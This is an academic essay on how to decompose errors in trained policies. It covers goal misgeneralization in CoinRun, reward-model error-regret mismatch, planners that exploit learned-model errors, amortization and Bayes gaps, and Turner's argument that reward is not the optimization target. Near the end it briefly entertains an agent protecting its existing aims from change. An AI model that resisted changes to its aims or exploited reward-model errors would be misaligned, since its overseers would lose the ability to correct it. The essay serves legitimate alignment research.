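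Suppose a training method guarantees only that its policy is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that always pursues the proxy can satisfy this guarantee. If levels where the proxy conflicts with the objective make up a larger share β of those met in use, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than C in each, the policy can fall short of the best by more than βC. In the five-cell row, a policy that loses 0.01 in training would lose everything if the coin were always on the left.

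The theorem establishes only that such a policy is possible, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested how often training produces one. In three grid games, they varied from 0.001% to 10% the share of levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy. In two of the games, ordinary training produced agents that followed the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this.

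They propose replacing average return with worst-case regret. An adversary looks for levels where the agent's return falls furthest below the best possible, and the agent trains on those. In the five-cell row, the adversary would always put the coin on the left, which raises the table's regret from 0.01 to 1 and leaves the coin planner's at 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any distribution of the levels.

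In practice, their most flexible adversary prevented misgeneralization in all three games at every nonzero share they tested, as long as it could calculate regret exactly. When it had to estimate regret, it did worse than ordinary training in one game. Worst-case regret can separate the coin planner from the right-end planner, but it depends only on behavior and doesn't separate the right-end planner from the table, since both have a worst-case regret of 1.

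### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

The best-known case of a moved coin is the CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Their agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, so training excluded the cases that mattered, as in the last row of the table above. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun, but 2% would not have been enough in two of the games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used.

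Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for a failure in which an agent in a new situation still acts competently but gets low reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different reward. To make this precise, they compare how well an agent's path is explained by pursuit of some goal and by a fixed rule for responding to what it observed. In a simple grid, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position and 0.067 for paths that wandered before joining a memorized route.

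This method distinguishes competent failure from incompetent failure but, like other behavioral measures, it can't distinguish a planner from a lookup table that takes the same path. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the formal definition does not specify what counts as low reward. This matters in CoinRun, where an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline that chose randomly among rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. Its score alone would also fit an agent that was trying to reach coins but was bad at it, but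 researchers could see it run past coins without trying to get them.

Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the same agent failed differently. The actor chooses moves, while the critic estimates future reward and is used to train the actor. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. A single number for the agent's excess risk can't represent this kind of difference between the actor and the critic.

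*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which the policy had no room for a search because it was a decision tree, a fixed series of tests on the input. In training, the goal was always in the same corner of a grid and the lava never moved. The tree was small enough to read, and it showed that the agent had not learned the actual task. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. The work presents this as goal misgeneralization, although getting stuck is arguably closer to a failure of ability. Either way, an agent can pass its training task and fail when the goal moves without having any goal stored inside it.

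In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what agents prefer in situations that training left open. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them to reach a different object. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, many of which it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

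The agents' choices were largely consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give every object a single score, and these scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than color, but not always. In one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

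An agent that ranks objects by an inner criterion would choose consistently, but so would an agent with a habit of moving toward crosses. The experiment is clearer evidence about the effect of training history. Agents kept some attraction to features of their first goal after training on the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change their final preferences significantly. Two agents could therefore do equally well on the task they trained on last and still differ in their behavioral preferences because of their earlier training.

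*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) had already described this problem for machine learning in general. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new cases from the training distribution. The paper found that arbitrary training choices that made no difference on such cases could have large effects in a new domain. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) offers a way to study the problem in language models. It treats a model as a mixture of policies, where reinforcement learning should amplify those that earn high reward on the training prompts. Two policies that earn the same reward on those prompts would be amplified equally, even if they differ on every other prompt.

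### When the policy changes the data it meets

The standard decomposition assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution. In reinforcement learning, the starting situations may come from such a distribution, but later situations depend on what the agent does. Counting each episode as a single case, as in the moved-coin calculation, avoids this problem but does not show where in the episode an agent goes wrong.

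To locate the errors, let Δ(s, a) be the loss in the best achievable return when an agent takes action a in situation s. It is zero if the agent could still do as well as before. *Projected Distillation* (2026) proves a version of a useful identity for language models, with J for expected return and J* for the best possible:

$$J^{*} - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \Delta(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

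Each Δ is the best achievable return before a move, minus the sum of the reward for the move and the best achievable return after it. Adding up the Δs cancels the intermediate values and leaves the best achievable return from the start minus the return the agent got. The expectation is over situations that the policy π reaches, so checking its moves in situations that another policy reaches can give a different answer.

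In the five-cell row, this difference can reach its maximum. With the coin in cell 1, the coin planner visits cell 3 and then cell 2. The table would go right in both cells, but neither move alone would put the coin out of reach, because an agent could turn around and still get there within four steps. The table's total error is therefore 0 when measured in the coin planner's situations. When the table runs by itself, it goes from cell 3 to cell 4 and then to cell 5. The second move puts the coin out of reach, so the table's total error is 1.

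Imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions, often has this problem. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that small mistakes can take a robot into situations the expert rarely met, where it makes further mistakes. Suppose a policy makes a mistake in 1% of the expert's situations and never recovers after its first mistake. On average, it would make one mistake on 100 steps of expert data, but would be off course for about 37 of 100 steps when running by itself. The gap can be much larger with continuous actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that even with a simple expert and a simple policy, the policy's error when running by itself can exceed its error on expert data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

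DAgger, a standard remedy, runs the learned policy, collects the expert's choice of action for the situations the policy reached, and adds these examples to the training data. The training cases then match the situations the policy reaches, but training on them changes the policy, so the process has to be repeated.

Theorists can still break down the error of a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the result looks different. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, bound the regret of natural policy gradient, a method that rescales the gradient before each step. For policies with two possible actions, and leaving out constant factors, the bound after T steps is

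$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{T}} + \left(\frac{D_\infty\, e_{\text{app}} + \kappa\, e_{\text{est}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{1/2}.$$

The first term is the optimization error, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The estimation error e_est and the approximation error e_app are errors in fitting the estimates of future reward that guide each update. Each is multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the training data cover the situations an optimal policy would meet. D_∞ is the largest ratio of the share of time an optimal policy spends in a situation to that situation's share of the starting distribution. If an optimal policy spends 20% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the starting distribution, D_∞ is at least 200, so a small approximation error can allow a large regret.

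Distribution mismatch therefore multiplies the other errors here, instead of being a separate problem that appears after training. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists four sources of error for a method that trains language models on a mixture of stored and newly generated answers: approximation, sampling, optimization, and the training target, which the method estimates from 24 sampled answers per prompt in the main experiments. The choice of models that write the answers affects the average loss, because it changes which answers end up in the data, but it doesn't change the target for a given answer.

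### Low error in a learned reward, high regret in the policy

Developers often can't write down the reward they want, so they train a reward model to predict it from examples and then train a policy to maximize the prediction. A small error in the reward model can cause a large error in the policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) calls this an error-regret mismatch. It proves that a low enough expected test error for the reward model guarantees low worst-case regret for the policy. It also proves that at any fixed test error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

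The two results are compatible because how low the error must be depends on the data. Suppose the coin is back in cell 5 and a reward model learns from recorded episodes. Half the episodes reach the right end, 1 in 1,000 reaches the left end, and the rest reach neither. The model predicts every reward correctly except that it predicts 1.1 instead of 0 for reaching the left end. Its average error on the recorded episodes is 0.0011. But a policy that maximizes the predicted reward goes left every time and never gets the coin, so its regret is 1.

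With these data, an average error below 0.001 would rule out such a failure. If the model rates the left end at least as highly as the coin, its errors on those two outcomes must add up to 1 or more. Each outcome makes up at least 0.001 of the data, so the average error must be at least 0.001. But if only 1 in 100,000 recorded episodes reached the left end, the same mistake would produce an average error of 0.000011. Whatever average error a developer accepts, the model could stay within it and still make this mistake if a small enough share of the episodes reached the left end.

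Reward models usually learn from behavior that an earlier policy produced. Training the new policy then shifts behavior toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including outcomes that were rare in the data. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier policy, but Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with this kind of penalty. Because the mistake is in the training objective, it would lead to the same regret whether the trained policy was a planner or a lookup table with the same action in every cell.

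A reward model can also rank every outcome correctly and still be bad for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a model can make learning arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly the same reward to all the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. In the five-cell game, a model that gives 0.501 for the coin and 0.5 for anything else ranks the outcomes correctly. But for the one-parameter policy that starts by going right half the time, the slope falls from 1.5 to 0.0015. One step of size 0.1 then raises the probability of going right to 0.50015, instead of 0.65. The policy therefore has a larger optimization error after any fixed number of steps.

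Experiments with language models also suggest that a reward model's accuracy is an unreliable guide to its usefulness in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between reward models' accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark, and how much they improved the language models trained with them.

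## Error decompositions inside the policy

A policy that searches when it runs can fall short by its own criterion as well as by the training loss. Dividing up this inner shortfall requires an inner objective J that scores candidates, a set of candidates, the best candidate by that score, and the candidate that the policy returned. If the policy can reach only some of the candidates, the best of those matters too. With a* for the best of all, a_C for the best within reach and â for the one returned,

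$$J(a^*) - J(\hat a) = \underbrace{J(a^*) - J(a_C)}_{\text{limited candidates}} + \underbrace{J(a_C) - J(\hat a)}_{\text{incomplete search}}.$$

One version of the coin planner scores 1 for reaching the coin, subtracts 0.1 for every step and carries out the highest-scoring sequence. With the coin in cell 5, the best sequence is two moves right, which scores 0.8. Suppose the planner considers only the eight sequences that begin with a left move. The best of these is one move left and three right, which scores 0.6. If the planner checks only one of those eight, four moves left, its plan scores −0.4. The total shortfall is 1.2, of which 0.2 comes from the limited candidates and 1.0 from the incomplete search.

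These numbers are on the planner's own scale. If the coin is in cell 1, a right-end planner that checks all sixteen sequences has no inner shortfall but never gets the coin.

The clearest examples of error decompositions inside a policy come from systems where people wrote the search or the scoring rule, so nobody has to find it inside a network.

### Planning with a learned model

Some agents combine a hand-written planner with a learned model that predicts the results of actions. The planner's candidates are sequences of actions, and the inner objective scores the outcome the model predicts for each. Such an agent can fail because the model is wrong or because the planner misses a good plan.

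Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, estimated how much each kind of error contributes in three simulated tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block into position. The planner's cost function compares the predicted final scene with the goal. On the block-pushing task, the standard planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new sequences around those, and repeats this 30 times.

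They define model error as the lowest failure rate any planner could achieve with the same model, cost function and computing budget, and search error as the rest of the failure rate. They say this mirrors Bottou and Bousquet's decomposition, with the planner in place of the optimizer.

Nobody knows the best possible planner, but any better planner gives a lower bound on search error. If it fails less often with the same model, the model can't have caused the extra failures. The standard planner sampled every action independently, although actions in the training data changed little from one step to the next. Yin and colleagues sampled one action for each block of steps and repeated it. Over 1,188 episodes with three models, failures fell from 135 to 61. So at least 55% of the original failures were search errors (at least 38% at 95% confidence), and model error caused failures in at most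 about 5% of episodes.

A planner can also fail by choosing a plan that the model overrates. Yin and colleagues tested another planner, which carries out the single plan with the lowest predicted cost. When it repeated actions, it solved 34 of 96 block-pushing tasks instead of 52. On 24 of these tasks, its plans had a median predicted cost of 0.132 but a median cost of 0.535 when carried out. Over a third of its planned movements were outside the range of the training data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planners' exploitation of model errors as a general problem.

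Yin and colleagues count these failures as search error because a different planner could have avoided them. If plans are judged only by predicted cost, a planner that returns the plan with the lowest predicted cost has made no search error, however badly the plan turns out. Anyone decomposing error inside the policy therefore has to specify whether plans are judged by predicted or actual results.

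### Why planning less far can be better

Even a planner that searches perfectly may do better by looking less far ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that estimate a model from data and then calculate the best policy for that model. The inner objective is the discounted return that the model predicts, and the discount factor γ sets a planning horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The paper evaluates the resulting policy in the true environment, using a fixed discount factor γ_eval that is at least as large as γ.

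Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or choose one of five later rewards. One of these is always 1.1. Each of the other four is 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. A planner that looks one step ahead takes the immediate reward and gets 0.1 less than the best choice would give.

A planner that looks two steps ahead compares all six options, using estimates from data. If it has one sample of each later reward, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the four risky options gave a reward of 5 in the sample. In that case, the planner chooses such an option and loses 0.6. Its average loss is 0.21, about twice that of the one-step planner. With 40 samples of each reward, its average loss falls to 0.04, and it does better than the one-step planner.

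The longer horizon hurts here because it gives the planner more options to overrate. Jiang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They fix the states, actions and rewards, and count the policies in Π_γ, the set of policies that would be optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities. When γ is 0, only immediate rewards matter, so the set contains a single policy if there are no ties. The set never shrinks as γ increases, and if some states offer a higher immediate reward than others, it eventually contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 10 states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The planning horizon therefore works like the size of the function class in learning theory.

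They define planning loss as the largest shortfall in true value from any starting state. If the agent has n samples of every action in every state and rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ the planning loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

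The left-hand term is the loss from neglecting distant rewards, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The right-hand term is the loss from relying on an estimated model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The proof for this term uses the fact that a policy that looks best in the estimated model can lose at most twice the largest error in the estimated value of any policy in Π_γ. At least one of these errors is more likely to be large when there are more policies.

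The bound is too loose for choosing a horizon. If rewards are at most 1 and γ_eval is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100. But with 10 states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the right-hand term at γ = 0.99 is above 100 unless the agent has more than 100,000 samples of every action in every state.

The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and two actions. On average, the best γ for planning was well below the γ_eval of 0.99, and it increased as the data grew from 5 to 50 short trajectories. In another experiment, the agent had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations before each move. An intermediate search depth was always best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

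*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) splits the loss slightly differently and compares the two parts to approximation and estimation error. The bias term is the loss from using the best short-horizon policy for the true environment. The variance term is the further loss from calculating that policy with an estimated model. In the example with six rewards, the one-step planner has a bias of 0.1 and no variance, while the two-step planner with one sample of each reward has no bias and a variance of 0.21. Neither paper's bound has a counterpart to optimization error, because both assume the planner finds the exact optimum for its model.

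Recent systems with learned models also show a limit to useful planning depth. *HaM-World* (2026) changed only the planning horizon of trained agents and found that the best value was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the original setting of 6. In *InJePA* (2026), a navigation system succeeded 64% of the time when planning four steps ahead and 58% when planning eight, and its prediction errors grew with depth.

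How well an agent plans with a learned model depends on which details the model gets wrong, as well as on the size of its prediction error. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) found that noise in details irrelevant to the decision did not hurt planning at any depth, while noise in relevant details did more harm the further ahead the planner looked. One learned model had almost the lowest total error of those tested, but planning with it succeeded only 4% of the time.

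### The amortization gap

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to generate data, such as images, from short numerical codes. Its decoder network turns a code z into an image x. Its encoder network takes an image and gives a probability distribution q over the codes that might have produced it. Calculating the exact distribution, or posterior, usually takes too much computation, so the encoder outputs a distribution from a simpler family, such as normal distributions with independent coordinates.

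The score for q is the evidence lower bound, written L[q]. It can't exceed log p(x), the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the image, and it equals log p(x) only if q is the exact posterior. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, divide the shortfall for each image into two gaps:

$$\log p(x) - L[q] = \underbrace{\log p(x) - L[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{L[q^*] - L[q]}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

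The candidates are the distributions in the family, q* is the best of them for this image, and q is the one the encoder returns. The approximation gap comes from the limits of the family. The amortization gap comes from using one encoder for all images instead of optimizing q separately for each.

To estimate the gaps, Cremer and colleagues carried out this separate optimization for up to 1,000 training images per dataset. With independent normal distributions, they found the following gaps in nats, the units of natural logarithms:

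| Dataset | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

If the separate optimization missed the true q*, these figures understate the amortization gap and overstate the approximation gap.

Changing the family can affect both gaps. Cremer and colleagues kept a decoder fixed and trained very simple encoders for it. Switching to a more flexible family reduced the approximation gap from 1.91 to 0.43, but it reduced the amortization gap by much more, from 43.22 to 12.86. The more flexible family's extra parameters also made up for some of the encoder's weakness.

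Training can also change which q is correct, because the decoder determines the posterior, whereas the best function in the standard decomposition is fixed in advance. With larger decoders, the approximation gap fell from 3.90 to 1.63, although the family of q stayed the same. Cremer and colleagues conclude that decoders learn to have posteriors that the family can fit.

The encoder doesn't calculate L[q] when it runs, so it has no inner objective in the strict sense. L[q] was the training objective, and calculating it also requires the decoder. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) attributes the amortization gap to the success of an "amortised search", but that search took place in training.

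With the decoder and the family fixed, the average amortization gap on new images is the encoder's excess risk, because the best possible encoder would return q* for every image. This gap can therefore include all three training-level errors. For example, Cremer and colleagues found that a larger encoder overfitted and did worse on new images than a smaller encoder with a more flexible family. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) proposes limiting the encoder's capacity for this reason.

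### Bayes Gap and Posterior Variance

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt while its parameters stay fixed. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) analyzes a simple form of it. Each prompt P contains inputs and noisy outputs of an unknown function f, followed by a new input x. The model's prediction of f(x) is M(P). Each f comes from a fixed mixture of function families, such as linear functions and a class of nonlinear ones.

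The candidates are the possible predictions, and the criterion is the expected squared error given the prompt. The best candidate is the posterior mean, M_Bayes(P), which is the average of f(x) over all possible functions, weighted by their probability given the examples. The risk of any model then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - M(P))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M(P) - M_{\text{Bayes}}(P))^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes Gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x) \mid P)\big]}_{\text{Posterior Variance}}.$$

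We can prove this by writing the error f(x) − M(P) as the sum of f(x) − M_Bayes(P) and M_Bayes(P) − M(P), then squaring it. Given the prompt, M_Bayes(P) − M(P) is a fixed number, and f(x) − M_Bayes(P) averages to zero because M_Bayes(P) is the mean of f(x). Their product therefore averages to zero, and only the two squares remain.

The Posterior Variance is the same for every model, and adding examples to the prompt reduces it. The Bayes Gap is the model's excess risk, as Fan (2026) also points out in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*. The identity therefore separates excess risk from unavoidable error but doesn't describe what happens inside the network.

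Wakayama and Suzuki then bound the Bayes Gap using training-level errors. Suppose pretraining uses N prompts with p examples each, and the network computes m features from each example. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the expected Bayes Gap is at most

$$\underbrace{m^{-2\alpha/d}}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N}}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

Here d is the number of input coordinates plus one, and α, which is at most 1, describes how smoothly the Bayes prediction changes with the prompt. If there are five input coordinates, α = 1, and m is chosen optimally, the bound shrinks roughly as (pN)^(−1/4). Halving it then takes about 16 times as many examples.

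The identity holds for any bounded model, but the bound requires more assumptions:

- The inputs are bounded, as are the functions, and the examples in a prompt are independent once the function is given.
- The Bayes prediction changes smoothly with the examples.
- The network gives every example equal weight, whereas a standard Transformer learns how much weight to give each one.
- Pretraining finds the network with the lowest sample loss, so no optimization error from training appears in the bound.

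The experiments used a standard GPT-2 architecture trained with Adam, which doesn't guarantee the lowest sample loss. A formula that combined p and N explained 91% of the variation in the measured Bayes Gap, while formulas using only one of them explained 3% or less. This supports the general form of the bound, but not its exact exponents. A harder test used three families of functions. At the lowest noise level, the network's mean squared error after three examples was 1.814, compared with 1.738 for the Bayes prediction, so most of the network's error came from real uncertainty about the function.

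Fan interprets in-context learning as amortized inference, in which the network approximates the Bayes prediction directly rather than explicitly running gradient descent on its parameters. He also cites research showing that Transformers can perform gradient-based updates as they process a prompt. A network that did so would have an inner loss as well as a Bayes Gap, and reducing one could increase the other.

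### When stopping early is optimal

Suppose a policy has to estimate an unknown mean μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It sees four observations x₁ to x₄, each equal to μ plus independent normal noise with variance 1. The training loss is the squared error of the estimate. If x̄ is the average of the observations, the Bayes estimate is 0.8x̄, with a risk of 0.20.

The policy finds its estimate m by gradient descent on an inner loss, which is half the mean squared distance to the observations:

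$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{4}(x_i - m)^2.$$

The gradient is m − x̄. Starting from m = 0, one step of size 0.8 gives 0.8x̄, which is the Bayes estimate. More steps move the estimate toward x̄, where the inner loss is lowest. The estimate cx̄ has risk c²/4 + (1 − c)². The first term comes from noise in the observations, and the second from shrinking the estimate toward zero.

| Inner steps | Estimate | Average inner loss above its minimum | Risk | Excess risk |
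|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.625 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.8x̄ | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.96x̄ | 0.001 | 0.232 | 0.032 |
| Until convergence | x̄ | 0 | 0.250 | 0.050 |

A policy with zero excess risk can thus fail to fully minimize its inner loss. Here, finishing the inner search would raise the risk from 0.20 to 0.25. The inner loss measures only the fit to the four observations and does not account for μ being more likely to be near zero. Stopping after one step corrects for this exactly.

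Training could produce this policy by adjusting the inner step size, since the expected training loss of a one-step policy is lowest at a step size of 0.8. If training ended at 0.9 instead, the policy would minimize its inner loss more closely, and the average inner shortfall would fall from 0.025 to about 0.006. But it would estimate μ less accurately, and the excess risk would rise from zero to 0.0125.

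The inner shortfall also depends on how the policy reaches its answer. Another policy might add a penalty of m²/8 to the inner loss and minimize the sum exactly. It would also return 0.8x̄, but with no inner shortfall. A third might multiply the average by 0.8. All three policies give the same answer for every set of four observations, so their excess risk is zero.

The gradient descent policy would be easy to adapt to more data. With 16 observations, the Bayes risk is about 0.0588, and a single step of size 0.8 gives a risk of 0.08. A second step reduces the risk to 0.0592. A number of inner steps that was optimal in training can therefore be too few in use.

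### Policies without an inner objective

The policy that multiplies the average by 0.8 doesn't score or compare candidates. It has no best candidate by its own standard, so its inner search error is undefined rather than zero. The same is true of the table that always goes right in the five-cell row.

A researcher could choose a criterion for the table and measure how far its moves fall short. The shortfall is 0 if the criterion is 1 for reaching the right end and 0 otherwise, but it is 1 if the criterion is 1 for reaching the left end instead. For a VAE's encoder, the decoder and the training objective supply a natural criterion, so the amortization gap is informative even though the encoder does not search. There is no such reason to treat either criterion as the table's own, and neither shortfall is evidence of a failed search.

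Some trained networks are harder to classify. In the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the activity that represents a path also determines whether the network keeps it. If the best path is defined as the one with the strongest final activity, the network always returns the best path, so its search error is zero however poor the path is. To find a search error, researchers would need an inner score that could rank a discarded path above the one the network kept.

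## Taking the training objective for the policy's goal

Textbooks often call reward the agent's goal, which makes it easy to conclude that an agent trained on reward will try to get reward. In steps, the argument is:

1. Training selects for policies that earn high reward.
2. A policy aims at whatever training selected it for.
3. The trained policy therefore aims at reward.

Step 1 describes the training process, and step 3 describes the computation that the policy carries out. Step 2 links them, but it is false as a general rule. In the five-cell row, training can select a table that has no goal. Step 2 also gives more than one possible goal. With the coin always in cell 5, training selects equally for earning reward, touching the coin and reaching the right end. The CoinRun agents kept running right even when reaching the right end no longer meant touching the coin.

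The conclusion may still be true of a particular policy, but it needs evidence about that policy.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case against this inference in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He compares training to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who aim to maximize it. He also points out that selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. For example, if the goal in a game is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

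Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Suppose that, after training in the five-cell row, a button in cell 1 delivers the reward and the coin delivers nothing. A reward optimizer that knew this would go left, while the coin planner would still go right. The definition is based on behavior, so an agent could meet it without representing reward anywhere.

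His positive account concerns what reward does during training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, an agent takes action a in situation s and then collects a return G. The update is

$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \alpha\, G\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s; w_k),$$

where π(a | s; w) is the probability of the action. The gradient points in the direction that makes this action more likely in this situation, and G determines how far the parameters move that way, or the opposite way if G is negative. The policy doesn't need to receive G as an input. Turner therefore describes reward as something that shapes the agent's computation, and he sees no reason why this should usually produce an agent that values reward above everything else. He does expect intelligent agents to value it somewhat.

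Turner also denies that reward is a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are. Developers often add small rewards for progress toward a goal because these speed up learning, even if they don't value the progress itself.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner objects that they assume more exploration than a real agent could survive. Even where such a theorem applies, it guarantees only how much reward the policy earns. The table in the five-cell row already earns the maximum.

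He also argues, more speculatively, that a capable agent might protect its existing aims. An agent that cares about putting away trash might avoid pressing a reward button because it predicts that doing so would make it care about pressing the button instead. One commenter objected that an agent able to predict this would also predict the higher reward, and would press the button to get it. That follows only if the agent scores its plans by predicted reward, which is the point in dispute.

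In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. Model-free methods don't learn a model that predicts the effects of actions.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Reward is the optimization target of the training process and also a target for the researchers who design it, since they compare algorithms and architectures partly by how much reward the trained agents earn. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the paper that introduced mesa-optimizers, argued in the comments on Turner's post that someone can call reward an objective and still agree that it affects the policy only through reinforcement. On this view, denying that reward is an objective adds no prediction about how the trained agent works. Specifying each time whether "objective" refers to the training process, the researchers or the policy removes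 this part of the dispute, but doesn't settle which policies training tends to produce.

### A bandit with swapped payoffs

One reply to Turner uses a two-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two levers. Suppose the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever always gives 0. A network with no input learns only its probability of choosing left, which training raises to 0.99. If a developer then freezes the network and swaps the rewards, the network still chooses left 99% of the time, because it receives no information about the rewards.

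Resuming training would help only slowly. The expected reward after the swap is 1 − p. If the network computes p from a parameter θ as 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the slope of the expected reward in θ is −p(1 − p), or −0.0099 at p = 0.99. With a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent needs about 1,080 steps to bring p down to 0.5.

A network with memory can behave very differently. Suppose it receives its own past choices and rewards, and trains on two-lever bandits. The better lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swap with probability 0.01 after each pull. After a long run of wins on the left, the probability that left is still the better lever is 0.987. By Bayes' rule, it falls to 0.940 after one loss, 0.790 after two in a row and 0.486 after three. A policy that maximizes expected reward would therefore switch to the right lever after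 three losses, with no change to its parameters.

Here, a model-free training method could produce a policy that pursues reward, so the type of training method isn't enough to tell us whether a policy does. But switching levers doesn't prove that the policy has an inner objective, because a simple rule, "switch after three losses in a row", would make the same choice here without estimating or comparing the levers' expected rewards.

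The reward such a network follows is also an input, separate from the number the optimizer uses. The two are equal during training, but only the input remains afterward. The network would stay on the left if someone fed it false reports of wins there.

A policy that plans with a reward model stores a predicted payoff for each lever and picks the lever with the higher payoff. If someone corrects the stored payoffs after the swap, it chooses the right-hand lever immediately, without having to lose first. If nobody corrects them, it keeps choosing the left one, just like the network without memory. Some real systems have this structure because their designers built it in. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a language model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. AlphaZero's tree search favors moves that it predicts will lead to a win.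 These systems do optimize reward when they run, or at least their stored estimate of it.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a network with memory on two-armed bandits. Each episode had 100 pulls and a new random reward probability for each lever. The network received its last choice, its last reward and the current pull number. After 20,000 training episodes, they froze its parameters and tested it on new bandits. It lost less reward than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than Gittins indices, which are optimal for this problem. These results are averages for the best five of 100 training configurations. When they removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.

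The network therefore used reward to learn which lever was better while its parameters stayed fixed. The payoffs did not change within an episode, so this test didn't require the network to detect a swap.

Researchers disagree about whether language models can learn from rewards recorded in their prompts. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, put a model's earlier answers and their numerical rewards into the prompt and asked it to try again. Its answers improved as the prompt grew, and they conclude that language models can optimize reward without changing their parameters. However, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, found that flipping, randomizing or removing the rewards left the improvement almost unchanged across six models and four benchmarks, even when they prompted the models to reason about the rewards. Shuffled or corrupted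 records of earlier attempts worked as well as real ones.

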